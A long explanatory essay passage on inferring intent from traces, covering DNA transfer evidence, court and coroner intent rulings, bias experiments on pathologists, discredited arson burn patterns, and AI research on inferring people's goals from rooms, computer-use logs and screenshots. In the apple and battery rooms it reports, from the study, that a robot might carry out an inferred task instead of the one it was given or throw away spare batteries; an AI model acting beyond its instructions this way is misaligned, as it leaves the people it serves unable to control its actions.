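| As published | 4/8 = 0.50 | 1/15 = 0.067 | 7.5 |
| All ten direct touches | 11/15 = 0.73 | 1/15 = 0.067 | 11 |
| All ten, adding 0.2 instead of 1 | 10.2/11 = 0.93 | 0.2/11 = 0.018 | 51 |

The evidence favours a direct touch on every version, but how strongly depends heavily on an arbitrary choice, because ten trials are too few to show how rare a rare outcome is. Even 51 is tiny compared with 10²⁷. If other evidence had put the odds that he touched the snap at 1 to 10, the published ratio would raise them to 3 to 4, still below even.

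The experiment's conditions favored the handshake explanation, because the second person pressed the snap immediately, before much DNA could rub off elsewhere. But the experiment tested only one route of indirect transfer. It also can't show when somebody touched a sheath or who carried it into the house. Someone who had innocently handled the sheath earlier might leave the same DNA evidence as the killer would.

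Alviar and colleagues cite surveys in which forensic scientists generally supported reporting on activities but said they lacked enough data of this kind. *Interpretation of DNA data within the context of UK forensic science* describes scientists using their own experience to give opinions about activities, such as saying that the results are what they would expect if the prosecution's account were true. Such an opinion is of limited use without the probability of the same results under the defence's account. Hicks and colleagues worry about courts hearing an enormous number for the DNA's source, then a list of ways DNA can travel, with no way to combine them. European guidance quoted in *The Importance of Critically Examining the Level of Propositions* therefore accepts source-level reporting only when there is no risk that the court will mistake it for evidence about the activity.

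### How courts infer intent

Courts infer intent from circumstances, such as what the accused said before and after the act, whether they brought a weapon, where and how often they struck, whether they had a motive, and whether they tried to hide what they had done. A circumstance is informative if a person with a different intention would have been less likely to produce it. Buying a can of petrol on the day of a fire is weak evidence against somebody who mows lawns for a living, but stronger evidence against somebody with no other use for petrol.

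The law also tries to stop jurors from treating a result as proof that somebody wanted it. Since 1967, juries in England and Wales have had to decide intent from all the evidence, and they need not infer it merely because a result was the natural and probable consequence of a person's actions. In *Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords held that when killing was not the aim, a jury may still find the intent required for murder if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the accused knew it. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled against telling jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts.

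Forensic investigators ask a narrower question than archaeologists ask about a grave or a journey. A jury may have to decide whether somebody meant to kill, but usually not why. A motive makes intent more plausible, but a prosecutor can win without one.

### Ruling on the manner of a death

American medical examiners and coroners sometimes have to judge intent themselves rather than leave it to a court. For each death they investigate, they record a cause, such as a gunshot wound, and a manner: natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. A homicide ruling doesn't require them to judge intent, because in this system it can simply mean that another person's actions caused the death. They do have to judge intent to rule a death a suicide, since the same injury may count as an accident if the person did not mean to die.

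In 1988 a working group organised by the US Centers for Disease Control published criteria for classifying a death as suicide. The injury must be self-inflicted, and there must be evidence that the person intended to die and understood the probable consequences. Evidence of intent can be explicit, such as a note or a statement, or implicit, such as unexpected preparations for death, a farewell, precautions against rescue or an earlier attempt. No single item of implicit evidence is conclusive, and many people who die by suicide leave no note. In England and Wales, coroners had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt until 2020, when the Supreme Court lowered the standard to the balance of probabilities.

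The National Academies' *Strengthening the U.S. Medicolegal Death Investigation System* (2025) illustrates how an examiner reaches such a ruling with the case of a 24-year-old man who died after two and a half days in a tribal prison in Montana. The medical examiner, Deland Weyrauch, found no obvious injury and, after dissecting the neck muscles, no sign of strangulation. But microscopic examination showed that the kidneys contained a protein that comes from damaged muscle. Muscle breakdown can stop the heart, and it has many causes, including some psychiatric drugs and struggling against restraints.

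Blood tests found two such drugs, which the man had taken before his arrest. Staff had put him in a restraint chair, so Weyrauch obtained the prison's video, which showed him sitting calmly. The evidence that he had taken the drugs in order to die came from the ambulance report. He had told the crew that he had taken all his tablets and that this was his first suicide attempt. Medical staff had recorded that he was alert and fully oriented, which is relevant to whether he understood what he was doing. Weyrauch ruled the death a suicide.

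The autopsy and the video showed much of how the man died, but without his own words they would have been about as consistent with an accidental overdose. Investigators often have no such statement. *Cause and Manner of Death of a Skeletonized Cadaver* describes remains with a gunshot wound to the head and no soft tissue from which to estimate the distance of the shot. The examiners could identify the probable cause of death but could not say whether it was suicide, homicide or an accident.

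### The same injuries, a different ruling

Examiners need background information to rule on the manner of death, but it can also influence them when it shouldn't. For *Cognitive bias in forensic pathology decisions* (2021), Dror, Melinek and colleagues sent 133 American forensic pathologists a description of a three-year-old who had died of a head injury. The medical findings were the same for everyone, but about half read that the child was Black and had been in the care of the mother's boyfriend, and the rest read that the child was white and had been in the care of a grandmother.

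| Version | Homicide | Accident | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black child, mother's boyfriend | 23 | 4 | 38 |
| White child, grandmother | 9 | 19 | 40 |

More than half of the pathologists in each group declined to choose, but those who did choose reached nearly opposite conclusions in the two groups. Because race and caretaker both differed between the groups, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Fewer than a fifth of the pathologists invited took part, and they judged a short written case.

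The researchers also found from Nevada death certificates that examiners had ruled homicide in 36% of unnatural deaths of Black children under six, compared with 24% for white children. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish bias, since the true homicide rates may differ.

The profession reacted angrily to the paper. Gill, Pinneri and colleagues (2021) published a commentary on it for the National Association of Medical Examiners, and Speth, Avedschmidt and colleagues (2021), a separate group of 23, published another. One of the paper's authors wrote in *For the Defense* that critics accused the researchers of fraud and ethics violations, that the association demanded a retraction, and that investigators found the accusations had no merit.

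The most serious objection is that diagnosis normally takes a patient's history into account, and a pathologist who ignores it practises bad medicine. Dror agrees that pathologists need context and says the dispute should be about how they use it. One could also argue that the caretaker's identity was relevant. If boyfriends kill children in their care more often than grandmothers do, the prior probability of homicide is higher when the caretaker was a boyfriend.

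That may be a good reason for a detective to pay more attention to the boyfriend, but it causes trouble when a pathologist includes it in an expert opinion without saying so. Suppose the caretaker's identity triples the odds of homicide. The pathologist allows for this and testifies to homicide, and the prosecutor then reminds the jury who was looking after the child. The jury may triple the odds again, so that the same fact multiplies them by nine. It will also think the body supplied evidence that came from a general belief about boyfriends.

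A second experiment used background that was clearly relevant. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) showed 252 people, mostly recruited through the same professional association, autopsy photographs from four real deaths by a single gunshot. Everyone saw the same photographs, but the written history and scene pictures that came with them suggested either suicide or homicide. Those given the suicide version made 153 final rulings of suicide and 25 of homicide, while those given the homicide version made 10 of suicide and 181 of homicide.

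In one of the cases, a group saw the autopsy photographs first, and 20 people ruled homicide and nobody ruled suicide. After the group read the suicide history, 19 ruled suicide and 2 ruled homicide. Between 42% and 50% of the final answers for each case are missing, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but such a large reversal is hard to explain by people dropping out.

Revising the initial opinion was reasonable if the history was true, because a credible account of a shooting can be much better evidence than a wound. But the final ruling depended almost entirely on that history, and someone who read only "suicide" on the certificate would not know that examining the body had first suggested otherwise.

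### When somebody has arranged the scene

The people who gave the examiners this history had invented parts of it and altered some scene photographs, for instance by removing a gun from under a body. A killer may do something similar by putting a gun in a victim's hand or emptying drawers to suggest a burglary. Investigators call this staging. Like the snack thieves in Teo and colleagues' experiment, the killer has thought about who will interpret the traces.

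Staging is hard to do well because, as with Cleland's broken window, the culprit has to deal with each trace separately. After death, blood settles into the lowest parts of the body and eventually stays there, so settled blood on the upper side suggests that somebody has moved the body. A person who was breathing during a fire usually has soot in the airways. The killer would have to know about these effects and have time to disguise them.

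But not every altered scene is staged. Ambulance crews move bodies, and relatives sometimes hide a note or cover a body out of shame or respect. Even real staging is evidence only of an intention to mislead. Someone who killed by accident and panicked may arrange a scene as carefully as a murderer, so a court still needs other evidence that the person meant to kill.

### Signs of poured fuel

For much of the twentieth century, fire investigators believed they could recognise arson from marks that they thought only poured petrol or another liquid fuel could leave. Fire spreads upwards, so burning at floor level looked suspicious, especially if the burns had the irregular outline of a puddle. Separate burned areas suggested that somebody had started the fire in several places. They also took deep charring, chipped concrete and a web of fine cracks in window glass as signs of an unusually fast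 or hot fire.

Investigators had learned most of these signs from one another and had seldom checked them against fires of known cause. They had mainly overlooked the effect of flashover, which *Fire Patterns and Their Interpretation* (Lentini, 2013) defines as the transition in which all the combustible surfaces exposed to radiated heat ignite. When a sofa burns in a closed room, hot smoke collects under the ceiling. At about 600°C, this layer radiates enough heat to ignite the furniture and floor below. The floor then burns without any liquid on it, and the burns are irregular because some parts are more exposed than others.

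After flashover, the worst damage is not always where the fire began. Carman (2013), in *Improving the Understanding of Post-Flashover Fire Behavior*, explains that fuel gases fill the room while oxygen nearly runs out in much of it, so the fire burns most fiercely where fresh air comes in. A doorway may char more deeply than a sofa across the room. Carman also cites full-scale tests by Putorti in 1997, in which rooms set alight by the same method had different burn patterns, probably because ventilation differed.

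The other signs had innocent explanations too. Water from a fire hose can crack hot glass, and moisture trapped in concrete can turn to steam and break pieces off the surface. Like the supporters of eoliths, fire investigators had underestimated how often such marks occur by accident.

### Two fires

In October 1990 a fire in a house on Lime Street in Jacksonville, Florida, killed two women and four children. Folio Weekly's *Nightmare On Lime Street* (2010) reports that the first police officer to arrive found Gerald Lewis, the husband of one of the women, in the front yard holding his three-year-old son. Lewis said the fire had started on the living-room sofa, but burns on the floor suggested that someone had poured fuel, and he became the main suspect.

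The prosecution consulted John Lentini, a fire investigator who at first thought the evidence indicated arson. According to WNIJ (2011), he calculated that an ordinary fire would have taken about 20 minutes to reach flashover. He then noticed an identical house two doors away that was awaiting demolition. Investigators furnished it to match and set fire to the sofa without liquid fuel. The room reached flashover in less than five minutes, and its floor had burns like those in Lewis's house. The prosecutors dropped the charges.

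The test showed that the fire Lewis described would leave the same marks as the one the prosecution described, so the marks could not support one account over the other. One test fire was enough to show this because the prosecution's argument depended on such a fire being practically impossible. The test did not prove that Lewis was telling the truth.

In December 1991, a house fire in Corsicana, Texas, killed the three young daughters of Cameron Todd Willingham, who escaped. Investigators reported puddle-shaped burns, low burning, cracked glass and several points of origin, and concluded that he had poured fuel through the house. Laboratory tests found traces of a possible fuel in only one place, at the front door, near where the family had kept a charcoal grill. At Willingham's trial in 1992, the jury also heard from a prisoner who said that Willingham had confessed to him. The jury convicted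 Willingham of murder, and the prisoner later withdrew his claim.

Investigators took the burn patterns as evidence of arson, and that finding largely settled the question of intent, because it is hard to believe that someone who poured fuel around sleeping children did not mean to kill them. One investigator went further and told the jury that the purpose of the fire was to kill the girls. Once people believed this, they could also interpret Willingham's behavior outside the house, such as moving his car away from the flames, as a lack of concern for his children.

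Texas executed Willingham in 2004, despite a fire scientist's last-minute report that the signs of arson were invalid. In 2009 Craig Beyler, whom the Texas Forensic Science Commission had hired to review the case, found that the investigators had no scientific basis for calling the fire arson. Nobody can now show how the fire started. Lentini (2012), in *The Evolution of Fire Investigation and Its Impact on Arson Cases*, writes that courts have wrongly convicted dozens of other people of arson. He adds that there is usually no DNA to clear them, because proving that no crime took place requires different evidence from proving that somebody else committed it.

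### Finding where a fire began

An investigator who looks for a fire's cause in the wrong part of a room will probably not find it. In 2005, instructors from the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives tested how well investigators could tell where a fire started. They built two identical furnished rooms, started a fire in a different place in each, and let both burn for about two minutes after flashover. They then asked 53 investigators which quarter of each room the fire had started in. Three investigators (5.7%) were right about one room, and a different three were right about the other.

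If everyone had guessed independently at random, they would have averaged about 13 correct answers and scored three or fewer in only about one room in 4,000. The investigators therefore did worse than chance, apparently because they had learned to look for the deepest charring and lowest burning, which in these rooms led them away from the fire's origin.

The investigators had only a brief look and could not move debris, interview witnesses or take measurements. Gorbett (2023), in *Fire Investigation Origin Determination*, adds that nobody reported the participants' backgrounds and that Carman did not present the exercise as a rigorous study. The exercise is good evidence that a widely used rule could mislead people, but poor evidence of the error rate in real investigations. In a later exercise with three rooms, 84% of participants were right when the fire had burned for 30 seconds after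 flashover, 69% after 70 seconds and 25% after three minutes, which is what guessing would produce.

Some earlier marks can survive a severe fire. Hopkins and colleagues reported in 2007 that patterns from the first flames persisted after flashover in their test rooms. Carman accepts this for those rooms but doubts that it holds generally, because Hopkins and colleagues said little about ventilation. The National Institute of Justice says it commissioned later experiments by the safety organisation UL, in full-size model houses, after investigators had mistaken the effects of ventilation for arson in some cases.

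### Ruling out every known accident

If no burn pattern proves arson, an investigator might still infer it by elimination. They might reason that the wiring was sound, the heater was off and nobody smoked, so somebody must have set the fire. Fire investigators call this "negative corpus", meaning they have no physical evidence of the cause they name.

In an invented example, a town has 100 serious house fires, of which 95 are accidents and 5 are deliberate. In 20% of the accidents, the fire destroys whatever would have revealed its cause. Investigators will fail to find an accidental cause in 19 of the accidents and in all 5 of the deliberate fires. If they call all 24 arson, they will be wrong 19 times. Failing to find an accidental cause raises the probability of arson from 1 in 20 to only about 1 in 5.

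If the fire destroyed the evidence in only 2% of accidents, the chance of arson would be over 70%. So the argument's strength depends on how often an accident leaves no sign of its cause, which is probably more common in the most destructive fires. The argument also works only if investigators have thought of every kind of accident. The team that excavated *Homo naledi* faced the same difficulty when it argued for burial by ruling out natural causes.

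The main American guide for fire investigators, NFPA 921, first appeared in 1992, the year of Willingham's trial. Its 2011 edition rejected naming a cause solely because the investigator has eliminated the others. Some investigators objected that an arsonist can use a match and take the box away, leaving nothing to find. That can happen, and the rule probably causes investigators to miss some arson. But they can still look for other evidence, such as threats, purchases or camera footage, and if they find none, they can record the cause as undetermined. Florida's state investigators did this after a building fire in Jacksonville in January 2024. The DFS Criminal Investigations Division's *Case Master Report* (2025) lists 184 hours of work on the case, which they closed in June 2024.

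### Deciding in advance, measuring errors and hiding context

Forensic scientists have drawn several rules from cases like these. One is to state at least two competing accounts, preferably before seeing the results. Hicks and colleagues give the example of a man accused of a sexual assault who says he only looked after a drunk woman overnight. If swabs from his fingernails yield her full DNA profile, an analyst may say this is what they would expect if the accusation were true. If the swabs yield only a partial profile, the analyst may suppose that he washed his hands, and say that this also fits the accusation. Writing down the probability of each result under both accounts beforehand makes it harder to fit whichever result appears to the accusation.

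The alternatives must also be ones that someone might seriously propose. An account invented to fit the results, such as "the suspect's DNA contaminated the sample", will always explain them perfectly, so comparing another account with it isn't a fair test.

Another rule is to measure how often experts are wrong by giving them cases with known answers. Suppose investigators report poured fuel in 90% of test fires that had it and 60% of those that didn't. Their report would favour poured fuel by only 1.5 to 1, however confident they were. In 2016 a panel of scientific advisers to the US president called for such tests of several common forensic methods. Judgements about manner of death are harder to test, because nobody has a large collection of real deaths in which the dead person's intention is known for certain. Agreement between examiners is easier to measure, but examiners who agree may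 all be making the same mistake.

The third precaution is to control what experts know when they examine the evidence. In linear sequential unmasking, which the National Academies describe, an examiner records an opinion based on the physical evidence before receiving the case background in a planned order. The examiner can then change the opinion but must record what changed it. Pathologists would still get the history they need, and a court could see how much of a ruling came from the body. The National Academies note that it is still unclear who should decide what to release and when, since that person has to know the whole case.

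An audit in Maryland shows how much a fresh review can change rulings on deaths. Officials ordered it after the state's former chief medical examiner, David Fowler, testified for the defence of the police officer who killed George Floyd. Twelve pathologists reviewed 87 deaths that had occurred during or soon after restraint, using files from which potentially biasing information had been removed. Three of them examined each case independently. In 36 cases, all three reviewers judged the death a homicide, where Fowler's office had classified it as undetermined, accidental or natural.

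The audit covered one office that was already under suspicion, so its results may not apply elsewhere. According to the Baltimore Banner, the audit was led by Jeff Kukucka, who had also worked on the 2021 experiment. Fowler had signed one of the commentaries on that experiment. Some of the disagreement was about definitions. In some cases the office accepted that restraint contributed to the death but did not call it a homicide, while the reviewers counted any death caused by another person's actions as a homicide, regardless of intent.

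That rule may surprise jurors, who are likely to hear "homicide" as an accusation. Law360's *Justice Requires Excluding Manner Of Death As Evidence* argues that courts should not admit these rulings at trial. Pathologists could still testify about the injuries and how much force would cause them, and the jury would decide what the person who used the force intended.

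## How do AI systems infer people's goals from what they leave behind?

AI researchers usually want to know what a person intends so that a machine can help, whereas a court needs to know the accused's intentions to reach a verdict. People leave most of their wishes unsaid. Someone who sends a household robot to the far door, for example, is unlikely to add that it shouldn't knock over the vase on the way.

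Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a robot could infer many of people's wishes from the state of the room they live in. The room is already arranged largely as they like it, because they have been living there. If a fragile vase is still standing in the middle of a busy floor, they have presumably been taking care to walk round it.

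### Working backwards from a room

The algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past treats a single snapshot of a room as the end of a series of actions that nobody saw. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's behaviour to a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. Researchers normally have a record of the behaviour, but this algorithm gets only the final state.

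The researchers call the resident Alice. They describe the room by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases or of apples in a basket, and assume that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm has to find the weights, and it does so in three steps:

1. It assumes that Alice is roughly rational. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes it. She chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good, but nearly always takes one that is much better than the rest.
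2. For a given set of weights, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have ended with the room as it is now:

   P(room | weights) = sum over all pasts ending in this room of P(past | weights)

3. It looks for the weights that make this probability as high as possible. Starting from a guess, it compares the pasts that fit the room with what Alice would be expected to do if the guess were right, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Then it repeats the comparison.

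The sum is the one in the crumb model, except that a past now either produces the observed room or doesn't.

In an invented example, two equally short routes cross a room, and one goes straight over a vase. If Alice doesn't care about vases, she takes each route half the time, so the vase survives one crossing with probability 0.5. If breaking the vase lowers her reward by 2 units, it survives with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. An intact vase after one crossing is therefore only about 1.8 times as likely if Alice cares about vases as if she doesn't. After five crossings, it is about 17 times as likely, with a probability of about 0.53 if she cares and 0.03 if she doesn't.

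If Alice minded a broken vase even more, the intact vase would be slightly more probable still, so the likelihood alone would always favor a higher weight. Shah and colleagues also use a prior over the weights, which prevents this.

Finally, the robot adds the inferred reward to the reward for following its instructions. It can't use the inferred reward alone, because the room as Alice left it usually scores so well that the robot would do nothing.

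### Five test rooms

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms, each with an incomplete instruction. They compared it with three simpler robots. One only followed the instruction, another also avoided any change to the room's features, and the third also avoided changes that would make other states of the room harder to reach. The table shows which robots did what Alice wanted when the algorithm knew where she had started.

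| Room | Instruction only | Avoid any change | Avoid losing options | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, with no mention of the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

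The toy train example shows why avoiding change is a poor substitute for knowing what somebody wants. The train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that avoided any change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past gave the train's position no weight, because the train would have moved whatever Alice preferred.

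In the apple room, the robot had no instructions. Two apples lay in a basket that had been empty when Alice started, and the algorithm inferred that she wanted apples picked, so the robot picked more. It isn't clear that people would want this, and Shah and colleagues point out that a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given.

The battery room has a train that stops unless somebody puts in a new battery. Alice started with two batteries, and now one is left and the train is running. She may have wanted the train to run or to get rid of a battery. Either preference would lead her to put a battery in the train, so the two are nearly indistinguishable, and the algorithm gave weight to both. This did no harm in the test, where either preference leads the robot to keep the train supplied. But in a house with a dustbin, a robot that acted on the same weights might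 throw the spare batteries away.

The vase in the last room stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but directly in the robot's way. It would have survived whether Alice cared about vases or not, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses was about 1. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, so the robot walked through the vase.

When Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting point, the robot avoided the vase. The algorithm had to consider every place she might have started, including some from which the shortest route would have gone over the vase. Shah and colleagues suggest that considering more possible pasts keeps the algorithm from relying too heavily on a few. That is true, and it also corrected a mistake in the first room, where the algorithm had inferred that Alice liked carpets because her likely routes crossed them.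 In the far-vase room, though, the robot reached the right answer only because the algorithm lacked Alice's starting point. Without it, the algorithm counted opportunities to break the vase that she never had, which made the unbroken vase informative.

The algorithm also has to be told how long Alice has been acting in the room. If it assumes only a step or two, almost any goal could explain what she did. If it assumes far too long, it still learns what to avoid, because the vase has stayed intact through even more chances to break. But it underestimates how much Alice wants apples, because someone who wanted them a lot would have picked more than two in that time.

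The basic premise can fail too. People need oxygen, but nobody arranged the atmosphere to supply it, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives a converse example, a room that is messy because its owner is too busy to tidy it. The paper adds that several people usually share a real environment, so its state results from all their efforts and constraints. No real person had lived in any of the test rooms. The researchers chose the features by hand and gave the algorithm exact rules for how each room worked.

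### From small rooms to simulated robots

Adding up every possible past works only when there are few enough to list. Lindner and colleagues sampled plausible pasts instead. They trained one neural network to predict the previous action from the present state, and another to predict the state before that action. Alternating between the two builds a plausible past one step at a time. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using its current estimate of the reward, and adjusts the estimate until the forward and backward simulations agree. It also learns its own features from examples of how the environment behaves, so nobody has to list them.

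They tested this on simulated robots, including a two-legged running machine called a half-cheetah. For each task, they trained a robot with the true reward, took snapshots of it moving, and gave the algorithm only the snapshots and a simulator. The snapshots recorded each joint's speed as well as its position. They compared the algorithm with a much simpler method that ignored the past and rewarded a robot for resembling the snapshot. The table gives the scores from one snapshot, averaged over three runs.

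| Task | Trained with the true reward | Simulating the past | Resembling the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |

The forward scores varied too much between runs to show which method was better, but the simple method was clearly better at running backwards. A snapshot of a fast-moving robot shows most of what it is trying to do. Similarly, in the detective experiment, four straight-line distances predicted people's verdicts about as well as a full reconstruction of the walk.

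Reconstructing the past helped more with unusual skills. From one snapshot of a half-cheetah balanced on its front leg, the algorithm learned to balance and move slowly forwards, though it sometimes fell. The simple method produced nothing similar. Leaping was harder to recover, probably because one picture of a body in mid-air fits many jumps. Lindner and colleagues judged these skills mainly by watching videos, since there was no true reward to score them by. They also found it hard to train networks that simulate backwards well, which limits how far into the past the method can go.

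### Who turned on the laundry?

Neither version of the algorithm includes general knowledge about people, so without evidence from the room, it can't infer that hardly anyone wants a vase broken. Language models have learned from enormous amounts of writing about what people do and why, so they start with a much richer prior, although it may be wrong for a particular person.

*MARPLE* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that provided an early test of whether that helps. In a simulated house, one agent might do the laundry while another fetches a snack. The solver must identify which agent caused a certain change, such as the washing machine being on. It sees the agents' movements up to some point, and its score depends on how early it can pick the right agent.

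People reached 80% accuracy after seeing 48% of the steps. The best of several programs that learned each agent's habits and simulated its next actions needed 58% of the steps to reach the same accuracy in houses it had trained on, and 81% in new ones. GPT-4 needed 95%. In the laundry and shower scenarios, it remained unreliable even at the end, when the answer was visible. Its written reasoning was mostly about where the agents had moved and what they were carrying, and left out changes to the house.

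The comparison was not quite fair to GPT-4. There were only two human participants, and they watched everything from the beginning, while GPT-4 received a written description of just two consecutive moments. MARPLE is also partly a test of prediction, because anyone shown half the steps sees what an agent did before it reached the washing machine, whereas an archaeologist sees only what was left afterwards.

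GPT-4 is now several generations old, and researchers have since built tests that come closer to inference from traces. *EnigmaForge* (2026) gives 25 frontier models fragments of a record, such as an invoice, a water-stained receipt and a photograph with pencil on the back, and the models must work out what the question is as well as answer it. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (2026) tests whether systems can identify the causes of real events when irrelevant documents are mixed in with useful ones, and *Watson & Holmes* (2026) compares the reasoning of people and language models. These tests differ so much from MARPLE that we still don't know whether current models need more evidence than people do to identify who acted in a house.

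A model that remembers the answer can also score as well as one that infers it from the clues. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) points out that a model may have seen the plot of a classic mystery during training, and that naming the culprit doesn't show which clues it used.

### From clicks to tasks

Most recent systems use traces from computers and phones, which are far more detailed than those people leave on a floor. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with screenshots and a record of every click and keystroke. A language model compares the screens before and after each event to identify what the event changed, then groups the events into activities such as submitting a request. Because people often switch between tasks and come back, the model uses clues such as recurring file names to assign each activity to a task.

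For each task, the system separately builds two descriptions and then reconciles them. One is a tree of goals and subgoals, and the other gives the order of the steps and which ones repeat. This is close to the distinction between a process's purpose and the process itself. Each description helped correct the other.

The researchers tested the system on 38 recorded work sessions, using each worker's assigned task as the right answer. To imitate multitasking, they cut up between 2 and 15 sessions and shuffled the pieces together. The system scored 0.974 at sorting the activities back into their tasks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On the original sessions, one AI judge rated the system's identification of the task correct in 36 of the 38, and another in 34. Real multitasking may be harder to untangle, because one person's tasks are likely to share more files and programs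 than separate recordings do.

The measured accuracy of individual steps depends heavily on which model judges them. GPT-5.5 rated 74.9% of the system's step descriptions as accurate, compared with 30.3% for an existing method that summarises workflows. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the figures were 87.8% and 68.6%. The new system scored higher with both judges, but their ratings of the same descriptions differ too much for either percentage to be a good measure of how often the system is right.

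Jiang and colleagues also ran a more practical test, turning each description into a guide for an AI agent facing similar tasks. Agents solved 18.6% of the tasks with these guides, 14.3% with the best alternative source, and 8.6% with no guide. The gain is modest, but this measure doesn't depend on an AI judge's ratings of the descriptions.

The system's descriptions contain sequences and repetitions but no choices, because a recording shows what a worker did but usually not the options they considered and rejected. Rejected options are often the best evidence of what somebody wanted. For example, a worker who copies figures by hand makes the same clicks whether they don't know about the import button or have decided not to trust it.

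### Asking users what they meant

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark whose correct answers are intentions that users stated themselves, rather than assigned tasks, which reflect what an employer wanted. It uses phone records that a manufacturer collected from 90 people in March and April 2024. The records contain taps, swipes and typed text, along with what was on the screen. When participants switched apps, they wrote a short statement of their intention. A typical intention is to order a latte without ice through a particular app.

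The system first describes each action in words. It then divides the stream of actions into segments and states the intention behind each. Yan and colleagues trained several small language models to do this, using real examples and many artificial ones, but tested them only on real records.

Before training, one of these models, Qwen-2.5-7B, found the correct boundaries of 12% of the segments, and after training it found all of them. Its statements of intention improved much less. Their score for similarity in meaning to what the user wrote, where 1 would be an exact match, rose from 0.24 to 0.49. In 100 correctly divided recordings that the researchers examined, most low scores came from statements that were too general or lacked details, such as the kind of coffee.

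The perfect score for boundaries doesn't necessarily show that the model can tell where one purpose ends and another begins. Users stated their intentions when they switched apps, so a model could do very well by learning to split the stream wherever the app changes, a pattern created by how the researchers collected the data. The model also had reference descriptions of each action. When it used descriptions that another AI model wrote from the screenshots instead, it found 93% of the segments.

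Yan and colleagues then had the system predict what users would want next and do it for them. The best combination completed 22.7% of the tasks. When they replaced the prediction with the user's real next intention, it completed 47.6%, so wrong predictions accounted for failures on about a quarter of the tasks. Most of the untrained models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so their low scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

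### Statements about a person

A single coffee order reveals little about a person. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that accumulates statements about a user from almost anything on their computer. A language model reads each new screenshot or email, proposes statements about the user, and gives each a confidence score from 1 to 10. It then retrieves earlier statements on the same subject and revises them. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system can assign high confidence that the user is invited, but much lower confidence that they need to buy or rent a suit.

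Eighteen people let the system read their last 200 emails and marked a sample of its statements true or false. They accepted 76% of them, including all of those with the highest confidence. Five others let it watch their screens for five days and accepted 79%. Many of the statements were about facts or activities, such as where somebody worked. A few went beyond these. For example, one participant agreed that they were unhappy with their job.

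Shaikh and colleagues describe the system's confidence as well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the statements are true. Their measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The system scored 0.17 on emails, only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 it would have got by giving every statement 76% confidence. On screenshots it scored 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every statement 50%. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but it makes the numbers less useful for deciding which statements to act on.

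One participant found that the system had inferred something about their interests, with fairly high confidence, from a phishing email. An inbox mostly contains traces of what other people did. The system was wrong about who left the trace, and it needed to identify that person before inferring what they wanted. A human investigator would not usually treat junk mail on a doormat as evidence of the householder's tastes.

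### From what people do to why

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for inferring people's motives. The system also starts with screenshots, collected over at least four days, and records what the user did. A language model then looks for observations that conflict or form a pattern and proposes a motive that would explain them, first within each day and then across days. One observation can support several motives.

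In one example from the paper, a person keeps busy with administrative tasks. This suggests a tendency to take on too much if it is grouped with evidence that they volunteer for extra work, but it suggests they are putting something off if it is grouped with a list of unfinished urgent tasks. The administrative work fits both motives equally well, so the inference depends on which other observations the language model selects.

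Nine people gave 174 ratings of statements about themselves from this system and the one that Shaikh and colleagues had built. The scale ran from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement). For depth, they rated whether a statement revealed something important about who they were, not just what they did.

| | Behavior Latticing | General User Models |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1.17 | −0.37 |
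| Accuracy | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in depth is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues say it came without a loss of accuracy, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). But a result can also fall short of significance because the study is too small to detect a real difference. From the published figures, the true loss could plausibly be anything from nothing to about 0.9 of a point. The best estimate is still that the statements about motives were somewhat less accurate, as one would expect when a system goes further beyond its evidence.

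Some participants were struck by what they read, and one said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. These reactions are encouraging but weak evidence that the descriptions are true, because people readily accept vague descriptions of personality as portraits of themselves. This is part of the appeal of horoscopes. Researchers could measure the effect by also showing participants statements written about someone else and counting how many of those statements they accept.

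A further test with 12 other people gives better evidence that the inferred motives were useful. An AI agent proposed ways to help with their tasks, sometimes using the motives and sometimes only the facts of the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the proposals based on motives 4.60 for meeting their underlying needs, and the others 3.84. They rated both kinds equally useful for the task itself.

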